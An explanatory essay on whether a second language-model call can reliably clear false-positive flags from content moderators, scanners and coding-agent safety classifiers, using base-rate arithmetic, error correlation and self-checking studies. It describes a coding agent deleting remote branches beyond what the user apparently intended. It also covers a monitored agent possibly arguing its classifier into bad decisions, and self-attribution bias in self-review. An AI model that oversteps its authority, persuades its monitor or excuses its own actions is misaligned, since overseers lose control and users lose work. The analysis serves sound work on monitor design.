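# Can a language model tell when its own flags are false positives?

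## What is flagged, who reviews it, and what counts as reliable

Many online services and software tools use large language models to screen users' questions, posts, videos, source code, and the commands an automated assistant is about to run. A cautious screen raises many false alarms. People have long sorted these out, but a growing number of systems now also call a model a second time to decide whether the first judgement was a mistake. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has replaced roughly half of its human moderation requests with language models.

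Cost explains much of the two-call design. Users of a busy video platform upload hundreds of millions of videos a day, and *Filter-And-Refine* (2025), which describes a moderation system for that scale, calls it prohibitively expensive to run a large model over all of them. Instead, a light model discards the low-risk videos and the large model looks only at the rest. This design also lets the first call flag too readily, on the assumption that a slower second call will correct its mistakes. Whether the second call does so has to be tested, and the answer depends on how that call works and what counts as a correction.

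### A nurse's question

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, discusses a user who claims to be a nurse and wants information about medications and overdoses. The model cannot verify the claim. Suppose such a user asks a health-information service what dose of a common painkiller would kill an adult, and the service screens every message.

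A model reads the message and labels it forbidden under the heading of self-harm. That verdict is a *flag*, and the call that produced it is the *flagging call* (in other systems, an older kind of classifier or a code-scanning tool produces the flags). The service holds back its answer and makes a *review call*, sending a model the question, the written policy on self-harm, and the reason for the flag (the user asked for a lethal quantity). The review call can *uphold* the flag as correct or *clear* it as a *false positive*, a harmless item that the flagging call marked as harmful.

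If the user really is a nurse and the policy allows clinical information for professionals, upholding the flag denies the nurse an answer that matters at work. Clearing the flag is a mistake if the user is in danger and wrote "nurse" to get past the screen, because it gives them the dangerous answer. These errors harm different people, and a system can make one often and the other rarely.

The wording of a message does not settle whether the risk is flagging it wrongly or wrongly letting it through. According to Askell and Carlsmith, the right response depends on where the model is working. If the business running the service has told the model that it assists medical teams in intensive care, it should be more willing to answer. If the business has warned that users may be emotionally vulnerable, it should probably decline, and if it is working as a coding assistant, it should hesitate and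 point to better resources. Someone therefore has to decide the correct answer before a reviewer can be scored, and in content moderation people usually do this by labelling examples against a policy. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which human annotators reached only moderate agreement on statements that were toxic by implication. Some of what a study counts as reviewer error is therefore probably disagreement about the policy.

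The remaining terms describe groups of messages. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 messages are harmful, so the *base rate*, the share of all items that are harmful before any flagging, is 5%. The flagging call flags 45 of the 50 harmful messages and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Its *miss rate*, the share of harmful items that it doesn't flag, is 5 of 50, or 10%. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless items that it flags, is 95 of 950, also 10%. Its *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct, is 45 of 140, or 32%.

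The review call receives only those 140 messages, so it cannot recover the five harmful messages that the flagging call missed. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) pairs a web-security scanner with a language model that checks the scanner's alarms, and it notes that the pair can never find more than the scanner found. A review call can therefore lower the whole system's false-positive rate but never raise it, and it can raise the miss rate but never lower it.

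### Choices in building the review call

Systems that share this outline differ in ways that affect every later measurement. The first difference is whether the model that raised the flag also reviews it. In the video system, a different and much larger model reviews the flag. In the coding tool Claude Code, the same model does both. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a quick yes-or-no call and, only if the answer is yes, a second call to the same model on the same input with an instruction to reason carefully.

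Using one model twice risks *correlated errors*, where both judgements tend to be wrong on the same items. If the word "lethal" alone triggers the flag on the nurse's question, it may well do so again on a second reading. Kath and colleagues relay a finding that gives this some support. Older chat models tuned for safety, among them GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat, labelled too much text as abusive, while some models without that tuning labelled too little, and these biases kept the same direction across datasets and differently worded prompts. A review call that amounts to rewording the prompt will therefore keep the bias. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of tools that use language models to probe computer systems for weaknesses, goes further and dismisses two prompts to one underlying model as "one detector with extra latency".

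Anthropic's second call differs from its first only in the final instruction, yet it clears most of the first call's false positives. But the first call is instructed to err on the side of blocking and can't reason before it answers, so the second has easy mistakes to find. Whether the same model can correct false positives that it would raise even when reasoning carefully is a separate and harder question.

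Designers also decide whether the reviewer sees the earlier verdict. In the nurse's case, it sees both the verdict and the reason. This may help, because the reason shows what to check. It may also cause *anchoring*, the influence of an earlier score or verdict on a later judgement. Hiding the verdict is difficult. Anthropic's second call gets no written account of the first call's decision, but including the question "is this a false positive?" in a prompt reveals that there was an earlier flag, and the wording might bias the answer towards yes.

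Reviews also differ in whether they add information. More time to reason may be enough to correct a hasty flag, but it cannot supply a missing fact. If the flagging call included only the nurse's message, and the review call also includes the fact that the service works for intensive-care teams, the review has new information. The scanner system in *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* goes furthest in supplying new evidence. For each alarm, it reconstructs the web request that triggered the scanner, resends it, and gives the language model both the request and the site's actual response. A good result from such a system would suggest that new evidence helps, but it would not show that a model can catch mistakes by rereading.

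A yes-or-no answer hides the threshold for clearing a flag, which in practice is set by the prompt's wording, as with Anthropic's instruction to err towards blocking. A probability lets whoever runs the service choose the threshold. Suppose the service's owner thinks clearing a correct flag is ten times worse than upholding a false one, and let *p* be the probability that the flag is correct. The expected loss is 10*p* from clearing the flag and 1 − *p* from upholding it, so the review call should clear the nurse's message only when *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%.

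Many systems return a grade that can be mistaken for a probability. The 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* sorts text about self-harm and other topics into four levels of severity, from safe to high. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a study of real sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, in which a model re-graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm, and again for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 means that the harm was bad, but it doesn't indicate how likely the grader is to be right.

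Finally, a call can time out or return something the software cannot read. A system fails open if it then lets the item through, and fails closed if it blocks it. Microsoft's filter fails open, completing the request unfiltered and attaching an error note. OpenAI's Guardrails toolkit also fails open by default, though a stricter setting raises an error instead. OpenAI's *Quickstart* calls the default "fail-safe", which readers could easily take to mean failing closed. Claude Code fails closed, with a message from Anthropic that the action could not be evaluated and is being blocked for safety. When the failed call was meant to review an existing flag, failing open clears the flag and failing closed upholds it, although no model has reviewed it. A study that excludes failed calls may therefore misdescribe how the system behaves, even if it describes the model's judgement correctly.

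### Two meanings of "its own"

A model that reviews its own flags may be checking its verdict on somebody else's text, as in the nurse's case, or a flag raised on something the model itself wrote or did. In an example from Anthropic's log of incidents, a user asked a coding agent, a model that runs commands on the user's behalf, to "clean up old branches", and the agent set about deleting copies of the work on a remote server, which the user may never have intended. If a check flags that command and the same model reviews the flag, the model is judging its own conduct.

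A model reviewing its own verdict could be biased for or against it. It might defend the verdict because it can see its earlier answer, and language models tend to continue in line with what they have already written. *Self-preference*, a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others, would add to this bias if the model treats the flag as its own output. The model would then uphold false flags, and the nurse would get no answer.

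A model reviewing its own action might excuse it because of *self-attribution bias*, a judge's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when it is presented as the judge's own. The model would then clear correct flags, and the branches would disappear. When the same model both takes the action and raises the flag, the bias could lead it to excuse the action or to defend the flag, and there is no reason in principle why one effect must be stronger.

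Neither outcome proves bias on its own. A model that misread "clean up old branches" when it acted may misread it again when it reviews the action, which would be correlated error rather than favouritism. An experiment can separate the two only if it keeps the item fixed and changes only whose work it is presented as.

In Claude Code, "a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of you", according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic feared that the agent might argue it into a bad decision. When Anthropic included the explanations and the output of the agent's tools, the classifier did worse on a test set of commands that went beyond what users had authorised. The explanations may have misled the classifier, but the transcript was also longer, and Anthropic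 thinks a shorter one is easier to read.

### What "reliable" has to mean

A reliable review call upholds few false flags and clears few correct ones. The first rate should be measured as a share of all false flags and the second as a share of all correct flags, because overall accuracy can hide a failure on either. In the invented example, 95 of the 140 flags are false, so a review call that clears every flag without reading it is right 68% of the time. It upholds none of the false flags, but it also clears all 45 correct ones.

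Accuracy also misleads because a model's score on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how it will do on flags. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025), a study of the human-rights effects of moderation by language models, reports the objection that a single accuracy figure hides the difference between easy and hard cases. It adds that accuracy falls dramatically where context is critical, as with satire or reclaimed slurs. A review call gets a disproportionate share of these cases because the plainly harmless messages never reach it.

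If the reviewer gives probabilities, they should be *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the flags it calls 80% likely to be correct are correct. Wisniak quotes a 2024 statement by Meta that it used language models to remove content from review queues when "highly confident" that the content broke no rules. This policy depends on that confidence being well calibrated. Calibration is not enough either, because a reviewer that answered 32% for each of the 140 flags would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell the nurse from the user in danger.

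Agreement between the two calls measures none of this, although it is the easiest figure to collect because nobody has to find out the truth about any item. A reviewer that upholds 60 of the 140 flags agrees with the flagging call 43% of the time, whichever flags it upholds. Those 60 could be all 45 correct flags plus 15 false ones, which would be excellent work, or they could all be false, with every correct flag cleared. A reviewer that upholds everything agrees perfectly and corrects nothing, and two calls that share a blind spot will agree on items where both are wrong. Low agreement doesn't show that a reviewer is bad either, since a good reviewer has to disagree often with a flagging call that is deliberately set to flag too readily. Only an answer from outside both calls can separate these cases, such as a pharmacist's ruling on the nurse's question or a test that runs the suspect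 code to see whether it breaks.

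## What probability theory says a second look can add

When harm is rare, most flags are false even if the flagging call is accurate. Stefan Axelsson made this point in 2000 about programs that watch computer networks for intruders, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that it still applies. In one of his examples, a disease affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test for it wrongly comes back positive for 1% of healthy people. Testing 10,000 people then gives about 100 false alarms for one real case. People tend to focus on the low 1% and forget how many healthy people it applies to, a mistake known as the *base-rate fallacy*.

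*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) retells the example and describes a detector of malicious commands that raised far more false alarms than its developers expected. It recommends accepting the false alarms and having human analysts sort through them, because a stricter detector might miss real attacks. A review call gives the analysts' job to a language model.

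The same arithmetic applies to flags raised by language models. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well models check citations and estimated that, if 2% of citations were bad, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms. This problem is hidden when a test set contains similar numbers of good and bad cases. In *SITO*, Tuzhykov (2026) evaluated a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and bullying. On a test set split about evenly between harmful and harmless messages, 95.7% of the service's English-language flags for social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or access) were correct. If only 1% of messages were harmful, Tuzhykov's conservative lower bound on that share is 8.3%.

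### Precision after review

Write *p* for the base rate, *s* for the share of harmful items that the flagging call flags, and *f* for the share of harmless items that it flags. Of the flagged items, the review call upholds a share *k_h* of the harmful ones and a share *k_b* of the harmless ones. An item chosen at random is harmful, flagged and upheld with probability p·s·k_h, and harmless, flagged and upheld with probability (1 − p)·f·k_b. Precision after review is therefore

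p·s·k_h / (p·s·k_h + (1 − p)·f·k_b)

In an invented example, a service receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. The flagging call flags 95% of the harmful messages and 2% of the harmless ones. That makes 950 correct flags and 19,980 false ones, a precision of 4.5%. A reviewer that upholds 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones leaves 855 correct flags and 1,998 false ones, which raises precision to 30%. If the reviewer instead repeats many of the flagging call's mistakes and upholds 60% of the false flags, 11,988 of them remain and precision rises to only 6.7%.

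Both reviewers clear 95 harmful messages. The flagging call had already missed 50, so the share of harmful messages that get through rises from 5% to 14.5% with either reviewer, although one brings a large improvement and the other almost none.

Setting *k_h* and *k_b* to 1 gives the precision of the flagging call alone. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) uses this simpler formula to estimate how detectors would perform when attacks are rare. The estimate assumes that the mix of harmful and harmless items changes but that each kind still looks the same. The formula can be very accurate. In *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), one detector averaged about 95% precision on two pools of data where most items were positive. On a third pool, where about a tenth were positive, the formula predicted 17.7% precision and the detector achieved 18.3%.

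The assumption fails if the reviewer is measured on ordinary messages, because in use it never sees the plainly harmless ones. So *k_h* and *k_b* have to be measured on flagged items. In the example, a reviewer that wrongly objects to 1% of the 999,000 harmless messages makes 9,990 errors. If the flagging call also got all of those messages wrong, the reviewer upholds half of the false flags despite its low overall error rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) similarly warns that when language models label content, error rates from a convenient validation set mislead if the riskiest items are also the hardest.

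The effect of a good reviewer is easier to see in odds. Before any flag, the odds that a message in the example is harmful are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies them by s/f, which is 47.5, and upholding the flag multiplies them again by k_h/k_b, which is 9 for the better reviewer and 1.5 for the worse one. Each multiplier is a *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more often a verdict occurs on harmful items than on harmless ones. For half of the upheld flags to be correct, a reviewer that upholds 90% of the correct flags could uphold only about 4.3% of the false ones. *Agentic Security* also describes two-stage checking as a product of likelihood ratios.

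### What rereading can contribute

A review call that receives no new information can still improve on the flag by reasoning for longer. Probability theory doesn't rule this out, because it describes a reader who immediately draws every conclusion a message supports, and a quick yes-or-no call doesn't do that. A model that flagged the nurse's question because of the word "lethal" might, after reasoning for longer, connect the question to the policy's exception for clinical information.

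Repeating a call can also average out random variation, since a model may answer the same prompt differently on different runs. How much this helps depends on where the errors come from. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of falsely flagging any harmless message each time it reads it. An identical second call would then clear 98% of the false flags. If the model instead flags the same 2% of harmless messages every time, its false-positive rate on a single call is still 2%, but an identical second call clears none of the false flags.

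Repeat runs suggest that a model's verdict on a given case is fixed much more often than random. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compare 50 pairs of answers ten times each, at the setting meant to minimise randomness, and it gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 of them. When Tuzhykov ran 2,332 test cases three times, 74 (3.2%) received a different decision in at least one run. That figure may understate how much a repeat run could help with flags. The first run produced only 18 false flags, and borderline cases are the most likely to change, so a fair share of the 18 could have been among the 74.

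Voting over repeated calls favors whichever answer the model gives more often. If a model judges an item correctly 70% of the time, a majority of three calls will be right 78% of the time, but if it is right only 30% of the time, the majority will be right 22% of the time. In a small test on legal documents, *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found that voting over three identical calls changed the accuracy of four models by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 repeat samples. Within two model families, larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of fully consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. These models are old, but if the pattern has continued, voting can correct fewer and fewer errors.

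Often, though, a new prompt changes only how readily a model objects. In signal detection theory this is the model's *criterion*, which is separate from its *discriminability*, or how well it tells harmful items from harmless ones. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under many standing instructions. All 13 refused more readily when the instructions stressed refusing than when they stressed answering. The instructions had smaller and less consistent effects on how well the models told unsafe requests from safe ones. If discriminability is held at its average under the answering instructions and only the criterion changes by the measured amount, refusals of unsafe requests rise from about 75% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 6%. The study measured refusals rather than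 flags, and the three strongest models were tested on no more than 30 requests per condition.

Extra text can have this effect too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, and varied the detail of the account of the checking that came with each recommendation. The models caught nearly every planted error at every level of detail. But the most susceptible model rejected 58% of correct recommendations when they came with no account and 96% when they came with the most detailed one. The two Anthropic models barely changed.

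A service can raise the flagging call's threshold without adding a second call, so a useful test of any reviewer is whether it does better than a higher threshold would. In the invented example, review reduces the harmful messages caught from 950 to 855. If the flagging call's scores for harmful and harmless messages follow two bell curves of equal width, the service could instead raise the threshold until the call catches 855. About 4,100 false flags would remain, for a precision of about 17%. The reviewer that reaches 30% precision does much better than this, but raising the threshold would be better than using the reviewer that reaches 6.7%.

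### Errors that two calls share

Using a different model for the review should help if different models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard and 42% of the time on the larger one. Picking wrong answers at random would give 33% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

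These percentages don't apply directly to flags. A review call has only two possible answers, so if it and the flagging call are both wrong about a message, they give the same wrong answer. The important quantity is how often they are wrong about the same messages, which the correlation between their errors measures. A correlation of 0 means that a mistake by one call makes a mistake by the other no more likely, and 1 means that they are wrong about exactly the same messages.

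Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured such correlations among models that had to pick the better of two answers. The average was 0.21 for ten judges built from five small open-weight models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, it was 0.56 on a general set of comparisons and 0.60 on a safety set. These three models were right 91 to 93% of the time on the general set, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Mistakes in the reference answers may explain some of this. When a reference answer is wrong, every judge that gets the item right is counted as making the same error, and such items would make up a larger share of an accurate judge's errors.

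In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models that judged how one sentence bears on another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Changing the prompt or letting the models reason step by step did not remove the problem.

To see what correlations of this size could do to a review stage, suppose that the review call is exactly as accurate as the flagging call. If it read every message, it too would flag 95% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones. Let ρ be the correlation between the two calls' errors, and assume that it is the same for harmful and harmless messages. The review call then upholds a share f + ρ(1 − f) of the false flags. In the invented example, that gives:

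| Error correlation | False flags upheld, of 19,980 | Correct flags cleared, of 950 | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 400 | 48 | 69% |
| 0.21 (ten open-weight judges, Hossain and colleagues) | 4,500 | 38 | 17% |
| 0.39 (nine judges, Kohli) | 8,000 | 29 | 10% |
| 0.56 (three leading models, Hossain and colleagues) | 11,400 | 21 | 8% |

Even a modest correlation removes most of the benefit. It also makes review less risky, because a reviewer that makes the same errors as the flagging call overturns fewer flags, including correct ones. The figures are only a rough guide, since the correlations come from other tasks and combine false positives with missed detections. The nearest direct measurement is in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026), where six models separately judged harmless items. Their errors had an average correlation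 of 0.33, and a majority of them raised a false alarm 13 percentage points more often than would be expected if their errors were independent.

When a model reviews its own flags, its two judgments probably share more errors than the judgments of two different models would. Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of one model that differed only in their random starting point. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. In self-review, the same trained copy makes both judgments, so even that difference in training is absent.

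Other evidence suggests that some pairs of models share far fewer errors than others. In the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07, though small models also make more errors. Tan and colleagues report that when one model consistently gave the same wrong answer to a question, a larger model from another family consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. This test was much stricter than the one behind the 60% that Kim and colleagues found, because the questions were open-ended and the other model had to repeat the error in every sample, so the two results may not conflict.

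In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared pairs of reviews of software and documents with planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4, from another developer, raised this to 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from combining different models. Song also could not confirm where some of the same-model data came from.

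### The same answer in a different queue

The accuracy of a reviewer's stated probability depends on how well it matches the queue of flags under review. Suppose a reviewer calls some flags "90% likely to be a false positive", and 90% of those flags are false on a test set with equal numbers of false and correct flags. The odds that one of those flags is false are then 9 to 1. Since the odds were even before the review, the whole factor of 9 comes from what the reviewer saw in the messages.

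In a queue where 95% of flags are false, the starting odds that a flag is false are 19 to 1. Multiplying by 9 gives 171 to 1, so the reviewer should give a probability of 99.4%. Where only 20% of flags are false, the starting odds are 1 to 4, and multiplying by 9 gives 2.25 to 1, or 69%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to medical predictions, where developers often train a model on a more even mix of sick and healthy patients than a clinic sees. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a disease outbreak, when the same findings should lead to a diagnosis more often.

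Improving the flagging call therefore makes the reviewer poorly calibrated. In the invented example, about 95% of flags are false. If the service's owner cut the share of harmless messages flagged from 2% to 0.02%, about 200 false flags would remain beside the 950 correct ones, and the reviewer's "90%" should become about 65%. A review prompt tuned on the old queue would then clear flags far too readily.

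The correction has two requirements that a service may not meet. Someone has to label a random sample of the queue to estimate what share of its flags are false. The false flags in the queue also have to resemble those in the test set, and the correct flags have to resemble the test set's correct flags, so that only the proportions differ. A new flagging model may break this second condition by making new kinds of mistakes, and so may users who learn to evade the screen. The correction also can't fix probabilities that were poorly calibrated to begin with, and experiments on models' self-checking often find poor calibration.

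### When clearing a flag is worth the risk

In the nurse's case, clearing a correct flag was ten times worse than upholding a false one. If it is *R* times worse, clearing a flag does less expected harm than upholding it when the odds that the flag is false are better than *R* to 1. If *R* is 100, the reviewer must be more than 99.0% sure that a flag is false before clearing it.

With *R* at 10, the reviewer that outputs "90%" should uphold a flag if half the flags in its queue are false, because the odds that the flag is false are then 9 to 1. It should clear the same flag if 95% of the queue is false, because the odds are then 171 to 1. Flores and colleagues point out that a model can support the right decision even if it is calibrated only around the threshold. If the threshold is 99%, a reviewer that outputs 99.9% when it should output 99.5% still makes the right decision, but one that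 outputs 99.5% when it should output 97% will clear flags that it should uphold.

The same reasoning shows whether a review stage is worth having when the reviewer only answers yes or no. The better reviewer in the invented example clears 17,982 false flags and 95 correct ones, or 189 false flags for each correct one, so using it is better than upholding every flag if *R* is below 189. It upholds 1,998 false flags and 855 correct ones, or about 2.3 false flags for each correct one, so using it is better than clearing every flag if *R* is above 2.3. The worse reviewer is useful only if *R* is between 14 and 84. A reviewer that barely raises precision can therefore still be worth having, but over a narrower range of *R*. If a mistaken clearance is hundreds of times worse than a mistaken block, the service should uphold every flag without using either reviewer.

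### What an audit of upheld flags misses

A service evaluating its reviewer will naturally check the flags that the reviewer upheld, because those block a message or remove a post. In the invented example, an auditor who checked all 2,853 upheld flags would measure the 30% precision exactly but learn nothing about the 95 harmful messages that the reviewer cleared. A reviewer that upheld half as many flags of each kind would have the same precision while clearing about 522 harmful messages. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), which studies automated code review, points out that a reviewer can raise precision by deleting findings, and that the report doesn't show how many of the deleted findings were real defects.

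The 95 harmful messages are among 18,077 cleared flags, about 1 in 190, so finding them means checking cleared flags as well. An auditor who draws 200 cleared flags at random has roughly a 35% chance of finding no harmful message, and would need to draw about 570 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Checking the flags where the reviewer's confidence was lowest would turn up more mistakes for the same effort, but it would miss the high-confidence mistakes, which may well be the ones that other models share. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models grading written work repeated the most confident errors of a different kind of grading model in 96% of their verdicts, compared with the 50% that their usual grading patterns would predict.

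Appeals don't reveal harmful posts that the reviewer wrongly cleared, because the people who wrote them have no reason to appeal. They are still useful for checking upheld flags, since someone whose harmless post stays blocked may appeal. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) shows how to use appeals even though few people file them. A claim of 99% precision on a million removals implies about 10,000 wrongful ones, so more than 10,000 genuine reversals on appeal would disprove it. The paper also warns that if the automated system, the second review and the audit all misread the policy in the same way, the claim will always pass this check. Auditing cleared flags with another call to the reviewer's own model has the same weakness, since that call is likely to clear the same harmful messages again.

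## Experiments in which models check their own answers

Researchers have tested self-checking mostly on questions with known answers, such as trivia and school mathematics. A model answers a question and then judges whether its own answer is right. A flag can be treated the same way, with the verdict "harmful" as the answer. The two possible errors are then upholding a false positive (accepting a wrong answer) and dismissing a correct flag (rejecting a right answer).

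### The first experiments

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on tasks that included trivia, arithmetic, maths word problems and programming. Suppose a model answers "James Monroe" to the question "Who was the third president of the United States?" A second prompt shows the model the question and this proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. Before a language model writes each token (a word or a piece of one), it computes a probability for every possible next token. The researchers took the probability of "(A)" as the model's estimate that its answer was right, and called it P(True).

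Answers to which the largest model gave a P(True) above 50% were right far more often than its answers in general, and this difference grew with model size. Without examples in the prompt, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%, but they became reasonably accurate when the prompt included 20 worked examples. The examples mainly improved calibration and did less to help the model separate right answers from wrong ones. They may have worked partly by showing how often answers of this kind are right. A model reviewing flags needs the same information about the flags in its queue, so a service could try putting labelled flags in the review prompt.

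Kadavath and colleagues expected a model's own answers to be harder for it to judge than answers written by people. A model produces answers that it finds plausible, so its mistakes tend to be ones it has trouble classifying as true or false, and it may also be overconfident about them. In support of this, models of every size found it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. However, a smaller model's mistakes are probably also more blatant, which weakens this evidence. The explanation doesn't require a model to favour its own answers, since nothing in the prompt told the model that the answer was its own. A model should have the same difficulty judging its own flags, because it has already found every one of those messages harmful enough to flag.

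In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), models answered questions, reviewed their answers and wrote feedback, then answered again with that feedback in view, and their accuracy fell. After two rounds, GPT-4's score on 200 maths word problems had dropped from 95.5% to 89.0%, meaning it had changed at least 13 right answers to wrong ones. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell most on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. On the maths problems, asking Llama-2 to report any serious problems lowered its accuracy from 62.0% to 43.5% after one round, while asking it to verify the answer and explain lowered it only to 58.0%.

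Earlier studies had reported gains from the same method, but they used the answer key to stop the model from revising correct answers. With the key, GPT-4 corrected 4 of its 9 wrong answers, which raised its accuracy to 97.5%, but without it the model couldn't tell which answers to leave alone.

This result is less discouraging for flags than it sounds, because GPT-4 had so few mistakes to correct. Suppose a reviewer repairs 4 of the 9 wrong answers (44%) but spoils 5% of the 191 right ones, or about 10. It does more harm than good. In a queue of 200 flags of which 190 are false, a reviewer with the same rates would overturn about 84 false flags and perhaps one correct one. Overturning a flag also doesn't require a new answer, whereas a model that rejects "James Monroe" still has to come up with "Thomas Jefferson". But a shortage of mistakes can't fully explain the result, because GPT-4 also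 lost accuracy on a set of harder questions, where only 49% of its first answers were right.

Huang and colleagues also found that some apparent self-correction came from a poor first prompt. In one earlier study, models had to write text that used a list of required words, and the review prompt described the task better than the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues reran the experiment, review raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the better description in the first prompt, the score was 81.8 without review and 75.1 with it. The same could happen with flags. If only the review prompt includes the policy's exception for clinical information, adding the exception to the flagging prompt might work better than any review.

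Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested whether models are better at choosing among answers than at producing them. Each model answered a question several times, and the researchers compared an answer picked at random with the one the model chose as best. In 54 of 56 combinations of model and task, the model's choice was not significantly better. On maths word problems, for example, LLaMA-3 70B scored 77.7% with random picks and 78.8% with its own choices. However, some of these failures may reflect a lack of variety in the samples, because when every sample contains the same mistake, even a perfect judge has no right answer to choose.

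*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) tested how well ChatGPT could judge its own answers. ChatGPT answered 500 questions from each of three sets, then judged its answers with a P(True) prompt. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it correctly classified 54.0% of its answers as right or wrong. Since 40.9% of the answers were right, labelling every answer as wrong would have scored 59.1%. On TriviaQA it scored 83.8%, and labelling every answer as right would have scored 86.4%. When the model could search the web while checking, its scores rose to 76.5% on HotpotQA and 88.2% on TriviaQA.

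Yet ChatGPT did better than guessing on HotpotQA, where its confidence scores had an *AUROC* of 0.71. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model usually ranked its right answers above its wrong ones, and its verdicts were poor largely because it set the threshold between them in the wrong place. This partly reconciles the early studies, because a model can have useful information about its mistakes and still make poor yes-or-no judgements. A service with some labelled flags could adjust the threshold, but only if its reviewer returns a score.

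### Three ways to get a likelihood

The simplest way to get a likelihood is to ask for one. The review prompt might ask "How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that this flag is correct?", and the model might reply "85%". Models tend to give round numbers. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), 91.4% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, as were 61.1% of those from *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. In the nurse's case, the reviewer should clear the flag only if the likelihood that it is correct is below about 9%. A model that rounds to multiples of 5% would have to give 5% or 10% for a likelihood near that threshold, so the rounding could determine whether the flag is cleared.

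According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Training can reduce this overconfidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model that had mostly been confident when wrong learned to give its wrong answers much lower confidence, without becoming less accurate.

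P(True) computes the likelihood from token probabilities instead. If the prompt asks whether the flag is (A) correct or (B) mistaken, and the model assigns 0.72 to "A", 0.18 to "B" and the rest to other tokens, the likelihood that the flag is correct is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18), or 80%. This gives a finer scale than stated numbers, but token probabilities aren't available for many commercial models. Training a model to please human raters also tends to push the probabilities towards 0 and 1. Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed this by rescaling the probabilities. For a two-way choice, this means dividing the log-odds by 2.5, which turns 99% into about 86%.

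The probability a model assigns to a whole written answer is a poorer guide to whether the answer is true, because it also depends on the wording. A model that always names Washington as the first US president may still split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

A service can also repeat the question and count the answers. If ten review calls read the nurse's message and eight of them uphold the flag, the estimated chance that the flag is correct is 80%. This works with any model, but it takes ten calls, and it fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. In the test by Gou and colleagues, agreement among 20 samples separated ChatGPT's right and wrong answers on HotpotQA as well as checking with web search did, with an AUROC of 0.83 for both.

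Agreement among a model's answers is probably weaker evidence of correctness for flags than for open questions. A model that hasn't learned who the third president was may name several different people, and the disagreement reveals the gap. A flag has only two possible verdicts, so a model can misread a message in several different ways and still label it "harmful" each time.

### Whether a second call is worth making

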